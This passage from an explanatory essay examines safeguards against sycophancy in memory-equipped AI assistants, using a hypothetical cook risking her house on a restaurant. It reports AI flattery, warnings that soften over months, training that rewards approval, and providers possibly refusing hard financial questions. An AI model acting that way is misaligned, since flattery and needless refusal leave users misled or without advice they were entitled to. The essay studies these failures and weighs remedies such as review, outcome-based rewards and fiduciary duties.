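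With ten memories, this takes 11 answers, or more if the software repeats each one to allow for random variation. It can also miss the effect of overlapping memories. If two notes both describe her as confident, removing either one may change nothing, so the software should also remove similar notes together.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) lists proposals that assistants tell users when they are adapting to the users' preferences. But the studies covered here don't test whether such notices help people make better decisions. The cook might read "this answer reflects your confidence in the project" as a compliment, but would be less likely to misread "without your own prediction, the estimate falls from 60% to 45%."

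Commercial interests are now a practical question because ChatGPT carries advertising. Its first ads appeared in February 2026, in a section labelled "sponsored" beneath the chat, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far and 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

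Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans don't see its ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees them on the free and low-cost plans. A cook who is short of money may well be on one of those plans. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes how a language model interprets what a user wants over several turns before an auction selects an ad. A woman who has talked about a restaurant for months and now asks about remortgaging could be a valuable prospect for a lender.

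OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that's true, the assistant is in a better position than an accountant who earns a commission on a loan they recommend. The company still has a conflict of interest, even if the advice is good. Outside researchers could test OpenAI's claim by comparing answers to the same financial questions from many accounts, some with ads and some without.

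In experiments on people, disclosure could make clients feel pressure to help the adviser. That problem may be smaller here, because the cook probably wouldn't feel bad about disappointing a lender she has never met. But she may trust the ad more because it appears beneath six months of friendly conversation. A simple rule would be to ban loan ads beside questions about whether to borrow, which is closer to a ban on commissions than to disclosure.

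### Reviewing long conversations

An executive coach's supervisor usually hears only the coach's side. Someone reviewing an AI assistant's work could read the whole conversation and see, for example, that a warning about rent, first given in March, became milder every month although the figures never changed. A developer could send independent reviewers a random sample of conversations that have lasted for months.

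Besides open agreement, the reviewers would need to look for the subtler signs of sycophancy listed in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), such as leaving out an awkward concern or sounding as certain as the user. Each answer to the cook might look fine by itself, and the reviewers might see the problem only when they read all the answers together.

A modest sample would find common problems. If 2% of long conversations contained serious flattery, reviewers who read 150 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

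1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95

But they would almost certainly never read the cook's conversation. Sampling could improve the assistant for later users, but it wouldn't save her house. An automatic check whenever someone's home is at stake might do more for her. Jain, Park and colleagues suggest that models may be able to detect when they are mirroring a user, which could provide such a check.

Other models can also do some of the reviewing. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, the model that scored the answers came within one point of a human's score 88% of the time, but the scale had only five points, and one point could decide whether an answer counted as a failure. An AI reviewer may also share the assistant's blind spots, just as models share wrong answers about Colombian law.

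The main drawback is privacy. Six months of a cook's conversations about a restaurant will probably also cover her marriage, her health and her opinion of her business partner. Deleting her name wouldn't protect her much, since a few details about the site could identify her. The developer should ask permission first, although people who agree may have different conversations from those who refuse. The developer could also run the review on her own device and send back only a count of problems, but then nobody outside could check the reviewer's work.

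### Rewarding advice that turns out well

The cook would probably give a thumbs-up to "go for it" and a thumbs-down to "don't risk the house". A developer that trains on those ratings teaches the model to approve of users' plans. The developer could stop using ratings of advice on major personal decisions and use them only for things users can judge at once, such as whether an answer is clear.

The evidence that dropping the ratings would help comes mainly from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but that update changed several things at once. Dropping them also wouldn't remove every reason to please the cook. Financial advisers on fixed pay still went along with clients who brought their own ideas, and an AI company would still want her to keep using its product.

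A better reward would depend on what happens later. The model could record its estimate that the restaurant has a 40% chance of lasting three years, and the developer could ask her in three years whether it is still open. One restaurant proves very little. But suppose the model tells 100 similar people that their chances are 60%, when they are really 40%. The proportion that survives will have a standard error of

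√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049

or about five percentage points, so an exaggeration of 20 points would stand out clearly. Few accountants have 100 clients opening restaurants, but an assistant with a billion users might.

The developer should score the accuracy of the estimate rather than the restaurant's success, because scoring success would reward a model for discouraging everyone. People who take the advice and don't open a restaurant will still have no result to report, and those whose restaurants failed may not answer. After three years, the model that gave the advice will probably be gone too. Asking after three months whether sales matched the forecast would give a faster but weaker signal. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes new tools for advertisers to measure the effect of their ads, so some of what developers need to follow up with people may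 already exist.

### Asking for disagreement in advance

A coach can ask at the start for permission to challenge a client. The cook could give her assistant that permission in the first month, before she has grown attached to the plan: "Whenever I ask about spending money on the restaurant, start with the best reason not to." *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes users who already try similar things by changing the assistant's standing instructions, asking for alternatives or asking it to verify an answer.

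Vague requests have done poorly in tests. "Don't be sycophantic" left some models unchanged and made GPT-4.1 take the other person's side. In *MemSyco-Bench*, asking "Are you sure?" reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's performance by an average of 10% to 28%, depending on how the assistant stored its memories. The cook's instruction might work better because it asks for something specific that she can check, but it still needs testing. If the assistant objects to every expense, she will learn to ignore it.

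Suppose that in the fifth month she writes, "Stop being so negative. I need support." She is entitled to change her mind, and the assistant should respect that. Her request should change what it volunteers, but not how it answers her direct questions. It could stop bringing up the rent every week and still tell her, kindly, that it thinks remortgaging is a mistake if she asks.

For a decision this hard to undo, the software could also show her what she asked for in the first month and let her choose again. She might agree at the start that any change to the arrangement takes effect a day later. A much longer delay would be paternalistic, and pointless because she could open a different assistant. The software also has to update its stored notes when she withdraws an instruction, or the old instruction may keep returning.

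A coach needs courage to keep such a promise, because the client may end the contract. An assistant can keep it more consistently because it doesn't need that courage. But the cook has no obligation to the assistant. She may listen to a coach she respects even when she is annoyed, whereas she can close a chat window without embarrassment.

### What developers promise and what the law could require

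AI developers now publish rules about honesty that resemble professional codes. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out flattery and even white lies. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and should not encourage reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's equivalent, the Model Spec, as a "formal framework for model behavior". The Decoder reported that the February 2025 version said models should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

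Under both documents, the assistant may be gentle in answering the cook's question, but it should tell her that it thinks she is wrong. This duty of candour is clearer than any in the coaching federation's code. But a model may not follow the rules written for it. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update little more than two months after publishing that version of the Model Spec. Each company also writes its own rules and can change them, whereas a lawyer can't amend the rule on candid advice.

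A fiduciary duty would put some of this into law. *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (Balkin, 2017) proposes treating companies that operate robots and AI systems as "information fiduciaries" towards the people they serve. It argues that people who reveal sensitive facts to someone they depend on, as patients do to doctors, deserve a promise that the facts won't be used against them. Under such a duty, the assistant's provider couldn't use what it knows about the cook's hopes and debts to push her towards an advertiser's loan.

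In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) object that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with users'. They also doubt that a company that makes its money from advertising can be loyal to the people it advertises to, and worry that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures. Balkin answers the first objection by arguing that duties to shareholders don't allow a company to break the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the other two objections.

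Loyal advisers can still give bad advice, as the financial advisers who bought bad funds for themselves showed. A legal duty of competence would cover honest mistakes, but a court would have to decide what counts as a competent answer about remortgaging. Providers might respond by refusing to discuss large financial decisions, leaving the cook with no advice or with a less careful assistant. A narrower law would be easier to enforce. It could forbid providers to use stored personal information to sell financial products, and require them to record which memories they supplied for each answer about a major decision.

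### How the safeguards compare

The ratings below are judgements about the evidence, not scores from any one study. "Human evidence" means evidence that a safeguard makes professionals' advice better or more candid.

| Safeguard | Human evidence | AI evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first without the user's opinion | Weak; it made no clear difference to auditors | Moderate; hiding the information works better than instructions | May hide a relevant fact |
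| Second opinion from a memory-free copy | Moderate for independent human advisers | Moderate against deference, poor against shared errors | False reassurance when the copies agree |
| Clear or expire memories | Mixed; better for changing partners than firms | Moderate | Loses useful facts |
| Keep the assistant's warnings or a summary | Little direct evidence | Fairly strong, but from one memory system | Old errors can build up |
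| Limit what agents save | Little direct evidence | Moderate, but from one model | Loses some real preferences |
| Disclose memories and commercial interests | Mixed; sometimes harmful | Very little | Users may misread it or trust it too much |
| Review samples of long conversations | Weak | Very little | Privacy |
| Stop rewarding immediate approval | Moderate evidence that incentives shape advice | Weak; mainly one withdrawn update | Later outcomes are slow and incomplete |
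| Standing request for disagreement | Weak | Mixed; vague requests can backfire | Routine objections that users ignore |
| Written rules or a fiduciary duty | Mixed | Weak | Providers may refuse hard questions |
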